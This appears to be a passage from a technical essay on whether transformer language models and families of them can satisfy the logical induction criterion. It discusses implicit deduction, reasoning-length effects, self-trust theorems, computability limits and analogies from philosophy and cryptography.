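A network with more layers can carry out more steps before it writes anything. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) measured this effect on Horn clause problems. Each problem lists facts and rules, where each rule has one to three premises, then asks whether a statement follows. A problem's depth is the number of rounds of rule application needed to reach the answer.

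Small transformers were trained on problems of depth up to 6, with at most 30 statements, and tested on depths up to 12. Each model learned both to answer directly and to write out the derivation before answering. Because networks often use clues such as the number of rules, the training set also included pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers.

More layers made direct answers more accurate, but the size of the gain depended on the rules. The table shows this accuracy at depth 6 for models of the same width. Guessing would give 50%.

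| Layers | Rules with one premise | Rules with three premises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 59% |
| 4 | 92% | 60% |
| 8 | 95% | 81% |

When each rule has one premise, a network can combine "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C" before it knows whether A is true. Each layer can double the length of the chains combined this way, so three layers are enough for a chain of six. With three premises per rule, the number of possible combinations grows so quickly that the network has to derive one fact after another. Vompa and Tammet inspected the internal activity of an eight-layer model and found signs of both strategies. For a deduction of depth $d$, the answer typically became readable after about $\log_2 d$ layers with one-premise rules, but only after about $d$ layers with three-premise rules.

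A harder set of problems had a layered structure that the models had not trained on. An eight-layer model of the same width answered only 62% of the depth-6 problems in this set correctly. Going from 8 to 128 layers closed the gap between direct answers and written derivations on these problems, but only up to the training depth of 6. On deeper problems, the models still needed to write out their reasoning. Vompa and Tammet say that step-by-step derivation should need only about as many layers as rounds of deduction, and they cannot fully explain why their models needed so many more layers for six rounds.

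They also tested repeating a single layer eight times. On the layered problems within the training depth, the repeated layer beat eight separate layers by about 7 percentage points when it included the usual feedforward part, which processes each token on its own. Without that part, it showed no clear gain.

Models that learned to write out derivations alongside direct answers did better at direct answers, by an average of 19 points on the layered problems within the training depth. So a network can learn to do some of its deduction without writing it out. The same number of reasoning tokens can therefore correspond to different amounts of deduction in two networks, or in one network before and after training.

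Older results on commercial models show the same thing. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 true-or-false puzzles that needed one to three steps of deduction. The puzzles contained irrelevant statements and rules that are false in the real world. The table compares the models' accuracy when asked a plain question with their accuracy when told to reason forward from the facts. Each figure is based on about 300 answers, and guessing would give 50%.

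| Model | Plain question | Average tokens | Forward reasoning | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 20 | 69% | 542 |
| Gemini Pro | 48% | 3 | 72% | 488 |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 2 | 95% | 311 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83% | 316 | 97% | 455 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 88 | 98% | 423 |

GPT-4 did as well with two tokens as Claude 3 Opus did with 316. Every model improved with the longer answers, but the instructions changed along with the length, so the extra tokens may not explain all of the improvement.

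### Longer reasoning that makes answers worse

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found cases where written reasoning hurts, although the theorems about chain of thought might suggest that it can only help. They built a collection of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", with proofs in Lean. They trained some models to write a proof before the verdict "true" or "false" and others to give the verdict immediately. The training problems had proofs up to the median length, and the test problems had longer ones.

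The models that wrote proofs usually did better on problem sets that were *broad*, with a great variety of statements of any given size, but fairly *shallow*, with few steps per proof, while the models that answered at once did better on narrow, deep sets. The deepest set used the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long, and a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better on this set without writing a proof.

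Tong and colleagues found that models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes but had serious trouble finishing on deep problems. This seems to explain why writing out steps hurt most on the problems with the most steps. They also found that some invalid proofs ended in correct verdicts.

In a simpler experiment, they gave a one-layer network chains of symbols and asked whether one symbol came before another in the same chain. The length of the longest chain the network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered at once, but only with the square root of its width when it listed the symbols first. They attribute this to long lists spreading the useful information over too many tokens, but do not claim that the same mechanism explains the results in the larger models.

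None of this contradicts the theorems, which concern the best possible parameters. It is also unclear how far this applies to current reasoning models, because Tong and colleagues trained their models to copy fixed proofs. Reinforcement learning lets a network develop its own way of reasoning and may teach it when to stop.

Models trained in that way can also get worse with longer reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning models wrote more, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details and deduction puzzles with many constraints. The models they tested are no longer the newest, and they chose the tasks to bring out the problem, so the results don't show how common it is. But they do show that a model's belief can be predictably worse after more tokens. If such a decline continued over an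 endless series of questions, a trader could use the answer from the shorter reasoning to bet against the answer from the longer reasoning.

### No expected net update

The No Expected Net Update theorem, which came up earlier in connection with coin flips, has an exact form that can be applied to reasoning tokens. Take an efficiently generated list of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ and a function $f$ that picks a later day $f(n)$ for each day $n$. As $n$ grows,

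$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big) \to 0 .$$

$\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's own forecast on day $n$. It comes from the prices of sentences about the later price, such as "on day $f(n)$, the price of $\phi_n$ will be above 0.6". For a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, the definition is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{P}_n\big(X > \tfrac{i}{n}\big).$$

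Suppose that on day 5 the inductor gives probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to the claims that the later price will exceed 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its forecast of the later price is the average of these probabilities, 0.64. If today's price were 0.50, a trader could buy now and sell later for an expected gain of 14 cents. A logical inductor may make such mistakes early on, but it can't make them forever.

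For a network, the corresponding requirement is that its credence after 1,000 tokens should equal its forecast of its credence after, say, 10,000. If it assigns an 80% chance to ending at 0.95 after further reasoning and a 20% chance to ending at 0.05, its forecast is 0.77, which should also be its current credence.

A violation would be a drift in credence that one can predict without knowing the answers. For example, a network's credence in mathematical claims might rise on average as it wrote more, whether the claims were true or false. The usual graphs of accuracy against reasoning length are a poor test for this, because a sensible reasoner's accuracy also rises. Before anyone computes a digit of pi, such a reasoner gives each of the ten possible values 10%. Afterwards it gives one value 100% and the others 0%. Its accuracy and its confidence in its best answer have both risen from 10%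 to 100%, but its average credence across the ten values is still 10%, and nobody who didn't know the digit could have predicted which value would gain.

### Trust in later beliefs

No Expected Net Update allows a reasoner to become very overconfident, as long as it does so evenly in both directions. Suppose that a network calculates a digit in 1,000 steps and makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps. The chance that every step is correct is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If a mistake leads to a random digit, the final digit is correct about 43% of the time. The table shows two ways the network might report its credence that the digit is a 7.

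| | Before | If the calculation gives 7 | If it gives another digit | Average of later credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that allows for mistakes | 10% | 43% | 6.3% | 10% |
| Network that ignores them | 10% | 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

The averages use the calculation's 10% chance of giving a 7. Both networks satisfy the requirement of no expected net update, but the one that ignores its mistakes loses a lot of money because it sells shares in the other nine digits far too cheaply.

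A further theorem, Self-Trust, addresses this. Very roughly, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p .$$

A logical inductor should assign $\phi$ a probability of at least 95% now, conditional on later assigning it more than 95%. A network that had an accurate estimate of its error rate but expected to end up at 99% would fail this test before the calculation, because it should assign 43% conditional on later assigning 99%.

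The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that takes effect gradually, to allow for self-referential sentences. Let $\phi$ be the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, $\phi$ is false, so a reasoner that supposes this should give $\phi$ a probability near 0, however much it trusts its later self.

Actual networks may not deserve such trust. In the comparison of base models described earlier, calibration was poor after step-by-step reasoning on mathematical problems. The comparison covered only two ways of answering, not a series of reasoning lengths, but it suggests that reasoning can improve a network's answers while making its probabilities less reliable.

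Other evidence suggests that the network's internal activity may contain better information than its answer shows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small classifiers on the internal activity of reasoning models. The classifiers predicted quite reliably whether an intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the reasoning when a classifier's confidence was high cut token use by about 24% without reducing accuracy.

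A small classifier takes little compute to run, so a trader could use one. If the network's reported credence is 60% for every intermediate answer, but a classifier can separate answers that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 30% likely, the trader buys the first kind and sells the second. Using the classifier's output as the network's credence would remove this particular opportunity. But the classifier was trained on answers that people had already marked, so part of its accuracy comes from outside the network, and it may fail on other kinds of problem.

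These experiments give evidence about whether more tokens act like more days. On the tasks of Gema and colleagues and the deepest problems of Tong and colleagues, a reasoner would have had good reason to trust its earlier answer more than its later one. The experiments cannot confirm or refute the two theorems as properties of a network's belief sequence, because the theorems allow errors of any size for any finite time.

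### Calculating a digit of pi

With reasoning tokens, the network can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi even if that digit isn't in its training text or its prompt. It needs only a method for computing pi and enough time.

One simple method keeps a row of small whole numbers, about ten for every three digits wanted, and updates every number in the row once per digit. For 87,653 digits, it needs about 292,000 numbers and 26 billion updates. A network that wrote one token per update would need 26 billion tokens, about 200,000 times the 128,000-token window from the earlier example. Faster methods need far fewer steps, but they involve arithmetic on very long numbers.

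Accuracy would also be a problem. Even if the network made only one mistake per billion updates, its chance of finishing without one would be about one in 130 billion, so it would have to check its work as it went.

The method produces the digits in order, and the first 80,000 provide no useful evidence about the 87,653rd. A well-calibrated network's credence would therefore stay at about 10% for almost the whole calculation and then move close to 0 or 1 at the end. A long stretch of reasoning can be useful even if credence stays flat throughout it.

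Deduction is much easier for a network that can run programs. The network writes a short program in a few hundred tokens, an ordinary computer runs it in about a second, and the network reads the result. Most of the computation then happens outside the network, so the token count barely reflects it. Total inference compute is a better measure if it includes running the program.

Theorems about chain of thought are of limited use here because they count tokens relative to the length of the question. The phrase "the 87,653rd digit of pi" is very short, but each extra digit in the position makes the simple method take about a hundred times longer. The work therefore grows exponentially with the length of the question and eventually exceeds any polynomial limit on tokens. For the $10^{100}$th digit, the simple method would need about $3 \times 10^{200}$ updates. More computation would settle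 that digit too, but nobody will ever have enough, so 10% remains the sensible probability for each possible value.

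## Whether one fixed network can satisfy or fail an asymptotic criterion

The logical induction criterion is *asymptotic*. It applies to an infinite sequence of belief states and sets no requirement for any particular finite stage. A frozen network is a single finite object, so we can assess whether it meets the criterion only after specifying which infinite sequence it stands for.

Whether one fixed network can satisfy or fail an asymptotic criterion depends on how the network is matched to a sequence of days. It might supply only the first days of the sequence, hold the same beliefs every day, or reason for longer each day, with or without memory outside its context window. No published study seems to work this out for a single network, so the answers in this section are derived from the definitions and theorems of logical induction, except where a source is named.

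### The opening days of a longer sequence

Suppose a network fills in the first column of the spreadsheet, or a series of checkpoints fills in the first thousand, and something else fills in the rest. A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Closure under Finite Perturbations settles this case. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if somebody sets all its probabilities to 0 on day 23.

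The proof converts a trader that exploits one market into one that exploits the other. Suppose the two markets agree from day 100 on. The original trader can't always be reused unchanged, because its orders may depend on prices from before day 100. For example, a trader might buy $x$ shares of $\phi$ every day, where $x$ is the price of $\phi$ on day 1. If that price was 0.40 in one market and 0.90 in the other, the trader would buy different amounts in the two markets forever.

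Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by substituting the original market's price wherever the new trader's strategy refers to a price from before day 100. The new trader therefore also buys 0.4 shares a day, and from day 100 on, its orders and the prices it pays are the same as the original trader's. The two net worths can then differ only by a limited amount, which comes from the first 99 days, so if one trader's winnings or losses are unlimited, the other's are too.

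The proof assumes that only finitely many old prices need to be written into the new trader. This holds for belief states, which give nonzero probability to only finitely many sentences. A more general market could price infinitely many sentences on day 1, and the new trader would then have to be able to compute those prices quickly. A network also satisfies the assumption, because it prices only finitely many sentences, with one forward pass for each.

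A network that supplies only the opening days therefore neither satisfies nor fails the criterion, and the same is true of a trillion checkpoints. The whole sequence is still a logical inductor if the network is certain on day 1 that 1+1=3 and the logical induction algorithm sets the prices from day 2 on. The sequence fails if every sentence is priced at 50 cents on all the days after the network's, even if the network is the best anyone could build.

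A record of bets doesn't change this, because a trader who has won a dollar a day from a network for a billion days has still won only a finite sum. A long record of good predictions is also inconclusive. Provability Induction guarantees that, for any margin of error, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ will stay within that margin of 1 after some day $N$, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there is no limit on how large $N$ may be.

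### The same beliefs every day

The most natural sequence for a frozen network may be $\mathbb{P}, \mathbb{P}, \mathbb{P}, \dots$, with the same belief state every day. This sequence is infinite, so the criterion applies to it, and the sequence fails the criterion over Peano arithmetic.

One reason the sequence fails, given in the argument about endless training, is that a theorem too long for the context window has a price of 0 by convention, so a trader can buy it for nothing. The sequence also fails under any other convention for pricing long sentences, as long as a program can compute the prices.

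To see why, let $d$ be a program that computes the network's price for the sentence $\delta$, which is "program $d$ outputs 1". (A standard theorem of computability theory allows a program to refer to its own code.) If the price is below 50 cents, $d$ outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The program always finishes, so Peano arithmetic either proves or refutes $\delta$, and the network's price is on the wrong side of 50 cents in both cases. A trader can place the same order for one share every day:

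| Price of $\delta$ | Output of $d$ | Daily order | Plausible loss per day before a proof or refutation | Gain per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1 | buy | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1 | buy | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0 | sell | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 | sell | 0.20 | 0.80 |

As with the market that priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents, the trader's plausible losses stop growing once the proof or refutation appears, and its gains then grow without limit. This trader can keep repeating the same order because the price never changes, whereas the trader that bet on the dated sentences $\chi_n$ had to run a copy of the network to learn each price.

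The limit coherence theorem leads to the same conclusion. A constant sequence is its own limit, so if it were a logical inductor, it would give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking which probabilities are above 1/2.

No program can do this. In another proof, Garrabrant and colleagues use the closely related fact that no program can separate the machines that halt with output 0 from those that halt with output 1, even if any answer is allowed for all other machines. If a machine $M$ outputs 1, the sentence "$M$ outputs 1" is provable, and if it outputs 0, the sentence is refutable. A program that separated provable sentences from refutable ones would therefore separate the machines as well.

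This argument does not apply to a logical inductor, because no program can compute the limit of its prices, even though a program can compute the prices for any given day.

None of this means that the network must be wrong about a sentence it can read. Only finitely many sentences fit into the context window, and some finite table prices all of them correctly, with 1 for each theorem, 0 for each refutable sentence and coherent values in between for the undecidable ones. No trader that is restricted to these sentences can exploit such a table. Coherent prices are a weighted average over the truth assignments that the axioms allow, so the trader's average net worth across those assignments is always zero. If each assignment has a weight of at least 1% and the trader never risks more than 10 dollars, it can never gain more than 990. (The deductive process takes some time to rule out the other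 assignments, but only finitely many days pass before it does.)

Nobody could compile this table, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about $10^{1699}$ strings of 1,000 symbols. But the table exists mathematically, and its existence shows where the failure comes from. The sentence $\delta$ contains a program that computes the network's prices, so it normally has to contain the network's parameters. In the earlier example, the network's 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, far more than a window of 128,000 tokens can hold. The network never processes $\delta$, and the price comes from whatever rule covers sentences that are too long. If a network priced every sentence in its window correctly, $\delta$ could not fit there, because the network is bound to misprice it.

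A frozen network thus fails over the whole of arithmetic because of the rule for long sentences, and this failure is not evidence about how well the network handles short ones.

### Longer reasoning in a finite window

A frozen network can also produce different beliefs on different days if it gets more reasoning tokens each day, say $2^n$ on day $n$. Suppose the software always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), keeps the question in the context window, and drops the oldest reasoning tokens when the window is full.

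The next token then depends only on the current contents of the window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, there are about $10^{640{,}000}$ possible contents. If the network writes more tokens than that, some earlier contents must recur, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of tokens forever. Output sampled randomly from a fixed seed also repeats eventually, because a pseudorandom number generator has finitely many internal states too.

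The network's credence repeats along with the text, even if the number of tokens doubles each day. If the loop is seven tokens long, for example, the counts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on cycle through only three positions in the loop. Either the credence differs among these positions and a trader can buy low and sell high forever, or it is the same at all three and the price no longer changes.

A program can find out which of these happens by storing the contents of the window after each token, stopping at the first repetition and checking the prices in the loop. The limiting prices are therefore computable whenever they exist. No logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has computable limiting prices, so a network with a finite window cannot be one, however long it reasons. The same applies if the software lets the network move back and forth along a very long sentence, one piece at a time,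 because each sentence still allows only finitely many combinations of window and position.

This result matters little in practice. No computer will ever write $10^{640{,}000}$ tokens, although a loop may begin much earlier. The window provides about 2.1 million bits (266 kilobytes) of working memory, which is enough for a great deal of mathematics. Known methods can calculate a distant digit of pi with very little memory, in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the digit's position. For the $10^{100}$th digit, the number of steps would have a few hundred zeros, which is tiny compared with $10^{640{,}000}$. That digit is out of reach because the calculation would take too long, not because the window is finite.

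### Unlimited memory outside the network

Many systems let a network read and write files. If the storage never ran out, a fixed network could run the logical induction algorithm itself.

A Turing machine needs a table that specifies, for each internal state and each symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter. A universal machine can run any program written on its tape, and its table can be very small. Marvin Minsky described one in the 1960s with seven states and four symbols, so its table covers 28 combinations. At every step, the software could show the network the table, the current state and the current symbol, and the network would only have to copy the right entry. The tape would hold the program and the record of all earlier prices.

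With greedy decoding, the same prompt should always get the same reply, and only 28 different prompts ever occur. Twenty-eight tests would therefore be enough to check the network for all time, as long as the hardware works properly. If the network passed them and the tape held the logical induction algorithm, the columns of prices on the tape would form a logical inductor.

But the network's own mathematical beliefs would not affect those prices. A network that priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents would do just as well, and so would a card with the 28 entries printed on it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has discussed a similar puzzle about whether a waterfall could count as playing chess if its motion were suitably translated into moves. His test is whether the translator could play about as well without the waterfall. Here, replacing the network with the card would not affect the logical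 inductor, so the program deserves the credit.

Ordinary tool use is a mixed case. When a network writes a short program that calculates a digit of pi, the computer does the arithmetic, but the network supplies the method and the code, which no 28-line card could do. A network that wrote out the logical induction algorithm from memory would likewise show that it had learned an algorithm published in 2016, but the probabilities from its own forward passes could still be terrible. The same network would fail the criterion with a different program on the tape.

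### No computable waiting time

Suppose we did have a sequence that satisfied the criterion and wanted to know how long to wait before trusting its price for a particular sentence. Ideally there would be a function $f$ that takes a sentence $\phi$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ and returns a day with the following guarantee: if $\phi$ is a theorem, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > f(\phi, \varepsilon).$$

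Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a function, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations.

Their proof shows that anyone with such a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. The procedure runs two searches side by side, one for a proof of $\phi$ and one for a broken guarantee. For example, if $f(\phi, 0.01)$ is one million and the price on day 1,000,001 is 0.97, then $\phi$ cannot be a theorem. If $\phi$ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the Non-Dogmatism theorem implies that the limiting price is below 1. If the limit is 0.95, for instance, the price eventually stays below 0.99, and the second search succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always ends, and it gives the right answer.

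So even a proof that some training recipe yields a logical inductor would not give us a general rule for when to stop training. A rule based on the length of the sentence, for instance, would not work, because a program can compute length.

Traders face a similar problem. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) concludes that a trading process whose wealth may grow without limit over an infinite record does not guarantee a profit at a date fixed in advance. Nor can one compute how long to wait from the size of a program's description. That would require a computable bound on the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops. No such bound exists, because the function eventually outgrows every computable function.

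The result about logical inductors covers all sentences at once, and its proof depends on sentences that no known procedure is guaranteed to settle. A standard calculation settles every claim about a particular digit of pi, so the proof does not rule out a computable waiting time for those claims. It may be possible to prove much more useful guarantees for restricted classes of sentences, but they would not follow from the criterion alone.

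### Polynomial time on a single day

The criterion rules out exploitation only by traders that run in polynomial time, and this restriction also has no meaning on a single day. "Polynomial" describes how running time grows with the day number $n$, so any finite number of steps on finitely many days is within some polynomial limit. For example, a trader that takes $2^{1000}$ steps on day 1,000 is within the limit $n^{101}$, since $2^{1000}$ is about $10^{301}$ and $1000^{101}$ is $10^{303}$.

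Running a fixed network also takes little compute by this standard. A network with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations for each token it reads. This number does not grow with $n$, so a trader could run the network a billion times every day and still count as efficient.

A stricter limit than polynomial time wouldn't help. In their shorter account, Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, and in the full paper they note that limiting traders to $n^2$ steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. But this limit also restricts only a rate of growth. It applies up to a constant factor, which can be arbitrarily large, so it rules out nothing on a single day either.

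To say something about one network, we would have to replace the growth rate with actual numbers. Dragonevskiy does this by limiting how many related statements a single bet may combine and how much guaranteed profit is acceptable.

### An old objection to long-run standards

Philosophers had a similar argument about induction in the last century. Hans Reichenbach wanted to justify the rule that if $m$ of the first $n$ observations had some property, one should estimate its long-run frequency as $m/n$. He argued that if the frequency approaches a limit at all, estimates made by this rule approach it too. Hacking's *Discussion* explains that Reichenbach thought an estimation rule sensible only if it converges in this way.

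Too many rules converge. Suppose a coin has come up heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. Reichenbach's rule estimates 0.70. Another rule estimates 0.10 for the first million flips, regardless of the results, and then follows Reichenbach's rule. Both rules reach the same limit, so convergence gives no reason to prefer 0.70 after 1,000 flips.

Reichenbach's former student Wesley Salmon looked for extra conditions that would rule out the alternatives. In *On Vindicating Induction*, he used two, normalizing conditions and linguistic invariance. Roughly, the first requires the estimates for all possible outcomes to add up to 1, and the second requires that they not depend on the choice of words. The strange rule breaks the first if it gives 0.10 to both heads and tails, and the second if it gives 0.10 to whichever outcome we call "heads". Salmon argued that rules other than Reichenbach's lead to contradictions,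 but Hacking found difficulties with the argument. Decades later, Salmon (1991) acknowledged in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's case had not persuaded most philosophers.

Salmon's two conditions are still interesting here because they apply on any single day. The guaranteed profits that Dragonevskiy found came from much the same violations, in which the prices for a statement and its negation did not add up to 1, or prices changed with the format of the question.

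Another objection is that convergence is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. In a passage that Shaffer quotes, Laurence BonJour writes that a justification like Reichenbach's is compatible with "the deepest degree of skepticism" about induction. We could be sure that a method will eventually reach the truth and still have no reason to think its present answer is close. Likewise, learning that a network's beliefs were those of a logical inductor on day 40 would give us no reason to accept the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture.

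The philosopher Kevin Kelly judges learning methods by whether they are sure to reach the truth in the limit, so he faces the same objection. He responds by also counting how often a method might have to change its answer. Suppose the question is whether a program ever halts, and we can only watch it run. A method that answers "no" until the program halts will change its answer at most once. A method that starts with "yes" may have to change twice, because it must eventually switch to "no" in case the program runs forever, and must switch back if the program then halts. Counting changes therefore favours answering "no" while the program is still running, but it doesn't show that "no" is more likely to be true.

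The original objection applies to logical induction, as Closure under Finite Perturbations in effect proves. But the criterion demands much more than convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until a proof of it appears, and probability 1 afterward. This reasoner is eventually right about every theorem, but it fails the criterion because a trader who can list theorems faster than the deductive process proves them could buy a new one every day for nothing. The criterion excludes many sequences that Reichenbach's standard would allow, though it never excludes a particular belief on a particular day.

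### How a theory of limits can still help

The usual defence of asymptotic theories is that they guide the design of finite systems. Garrabrant and colleagues make this case by comparing their algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, but they argue that its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They hope that logical induction will supply a similar recipe for uncertainty about logic, and they expect engineers to build reliable systems more easily if they can relate their shortcuts to an ideal method whose behaviour they understand.

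That was a hope in 2016, and it mostly still is. There is some evidence for it, since Dragonevskiy cites logical induction as one source of the idea of setting a small artificial trader against a language model during training. The trader and the model are both finite, and the method doesn't use the limit theorems.

Complexity theory is a better precedent, since it also studies growth rates and has clearly been useful. Garrabrant and colleagues say Aaronson makes a compelling case that complexity theory must play a role in answering questions about logical uncertainty. One of his examples is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a table exists for conversations of limited length, so no test of limited length can rule it out by logic alone. The reason to rule it out is its size, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

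The same reasoning applies to the table of correct prices. A table with $10^{1699}$ entries cannot fit into the 112 billion bits of a network with 7 billion parameters. If such a network did well on sentences drawn at random from a very large class, it could not have memorised the answers one by one. It would have to use a more general method, which is a reason to expect it to do well on other sentences of the same class. This conclusion about one finite network comes from considering how quantities grow.

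Still, proofs in complexity theory often give explicit bounds that can be calculated for a particular case. The regret bound for gradient descent is also explicit, so although it concerns a growing number of rounds, it limits the regret after 10,000 rounds to 150 in the earlier example. A logical inductor has no computable bound of this kind that covers all sentences. Its theorems can suggest which faults to look for in a network, such as prices that drift predictably or prices for a sentence and its negation that don't sum to 1, but not how large a fault is acceptable.

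### The same problem with a single hash function

Cryptographers face a very similar difficulty and have a practical way to handle it. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for SHA-256. A good hash function is *collision resistant*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

Collision resistance is surprisingly hard to define for one fixed function such as SHA-256. There are $2^{257}$ inputs of 257 bits and only $2^{256}$ outputs, so collisions must exist. A program that just prints one colliding pair is short and fast, so the statement "no efficient program finds a collision in SHA-256" is false. Textbooks solve this by defining collision resistance for an infinite family of functions with longer and longer outputs, from which one picks a function at random, but the software people use relies on one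 function.

In 2006, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway pointed out that the collision-printing program exists, and we are protected because nobody knows how to write it. He proposed stating security results as explicit constructions that convert any attack on a system into a collision in its hash function, rather than as claims that no attack exists. If someone presents an attack, we can then write down a collision.

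A frozen network is in the same position as SHA-256. Suppose it always assigns a probability of 10% to each possible value of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, and ten traders each buy a share in a different value every day for 10 cents. Once the deductive process settles the digit, one of them gains 90 cents on every share and so exploits the network. That trader is as simple as a trader can be, but nobody knows which of the ten it is. Against a logical inductor, the same trader would win only a limited sum, because the price of the correct value would eventually rise towards a dollar.

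The bare claim that some efficient trader exploits the network is therefore almost uninformative, just like the claim that some program prints a collision. A claim in Rogaway's style would be more informative. Given the code of a trader that makes money from the network, we can run it to find which sentences the network misprices. Until someone produces such a trader, we can only report who has looked for one, how much computation they used and which sentences they tried. Cryptographers trusted an older function, SHA-1, on this kind of evidence for about a decade. In 2005 researchers announced a way to find collisions with much less work than trying inputs until two hashes match, and in 2017 another team published an actual collision.

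## Growing families of networks and combined measures of time

Another option is to judge the training recipe instead of any single network. A *growing family* is an endless series of networks that one recipe produces as size, data and inference budget increase. On day $n$, the recipe trains a network with $N_n$ parameters on $D_n$ tokens and gives it a context window of $W_n$ tokens. The network writes $R_n$ reasoning tokens about each sentence before the software reads off a probability. Those probabilities make up the belief state on day $n$.

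No published work seems to develop this proposal for logical induction, so the arguments below about the criterion are derived from its definitions. The measurements come from the studies named.

### One schedule in numbers

Suppose that on day $n$ the network has $10^6 \times 2^n$ parameters, trains on 20 tokens per parameter, writes $2^n$ reasoning tokens per question and has a window of $2 \times 2^n$ tokens. Twenty tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and inference takes about $2N$ operations per token. These approximations, which Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) also use in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, leave out the extra computation for attention in long contexts.

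| Day | Parameters | Training tokens | Reasoning tokens per question | Operations for training | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 billion | 20 billion | 1,024 | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 20 | 1.0 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.0 million | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 30 | 1.1 quadrillion | 21 quadrillion | 1.1 billion | $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

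Under this schedule, the day number $n$ again controls everything it controls in logical induction. Each day brings a new set of beliefs, more text (which can include the latest theorems) and more computation per question. The traders' time limit also depends on $n$.

The schedule also avoids the arguments that ruled out a single fixed-size network, because it sets no limit on the number of possible belief states or the length of a sentence that fits into the window.

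The window has to grow quickly, though. If it held only $n$ tokens on day $n$, a trader could write a theorem of $n^2$ tokens every day and buy it for nothing, because sentences that don't fit have a price of 0. A window that doubles daily eventually outgrows anything a polynomial-time trader can write.

None of this proves that the recipe satisfies the criterion. If the recipe trains each network from scratch, nothing forces the next network to keep the previous one's beliefs. One network might assign 40% to an unsettled conjecture and the next 60%, merely because they started from different random parameters. A trader could exploit such swings if they never died down.

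The proposal also has a drawback, because its verdict no longer applies to any network that people use. The billion-parameter network of day 10 could also come from a second recipe that stops growing on day 10 and keeps the same beliefs forever. The second recipe certainly fails and the first might pass, even though someone using the day-10 network gets identical answers either way.

No one could follow the schedule for long, because training compute grows about a millionfold every ten days and human-written text would run out. The recipe needs an endless source of text, such as a program that lists theorems or the network's own verified proofs.

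### One algorithm for the whole series

A growing family of networks needs one algorithm that produces every network in it. Complexity theorists call this requirement *uniformity*. Without it, somebody could build the answers into each network by hand.

Let network $n$ be a table of correct prices, like the one described earlier, for all sentences of up to $n$ symbols. This series of networks would assign certainty to each theorem from the first day the table was large enough to include it. But no program can produce the series, because such a program could be used to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

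The same trick works with a single bit. Let network $n$ contain one built-in bit that records whether the $n$th computer program ever halts. This family solves the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, although each network is trivial.

The logical induction criterion excludes such families because it requires belief sequences to be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues list computability first among their requirements for a theory of logical uncertainty. They note that this requirement rules out an earlier proposal by Hutter and colleagues, which has no computable approximation.

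Like the criterion itself, uniformity places no constraint on a finite number of cases. Any finite list of networks is computable, so no company's past releases could violate uniformity. Still, a series of commercial models is a poor example of a growing family, because developers change the architecture, the data and the later stages of training between releases, and nobody has an algorithm for the decisions they will make next.

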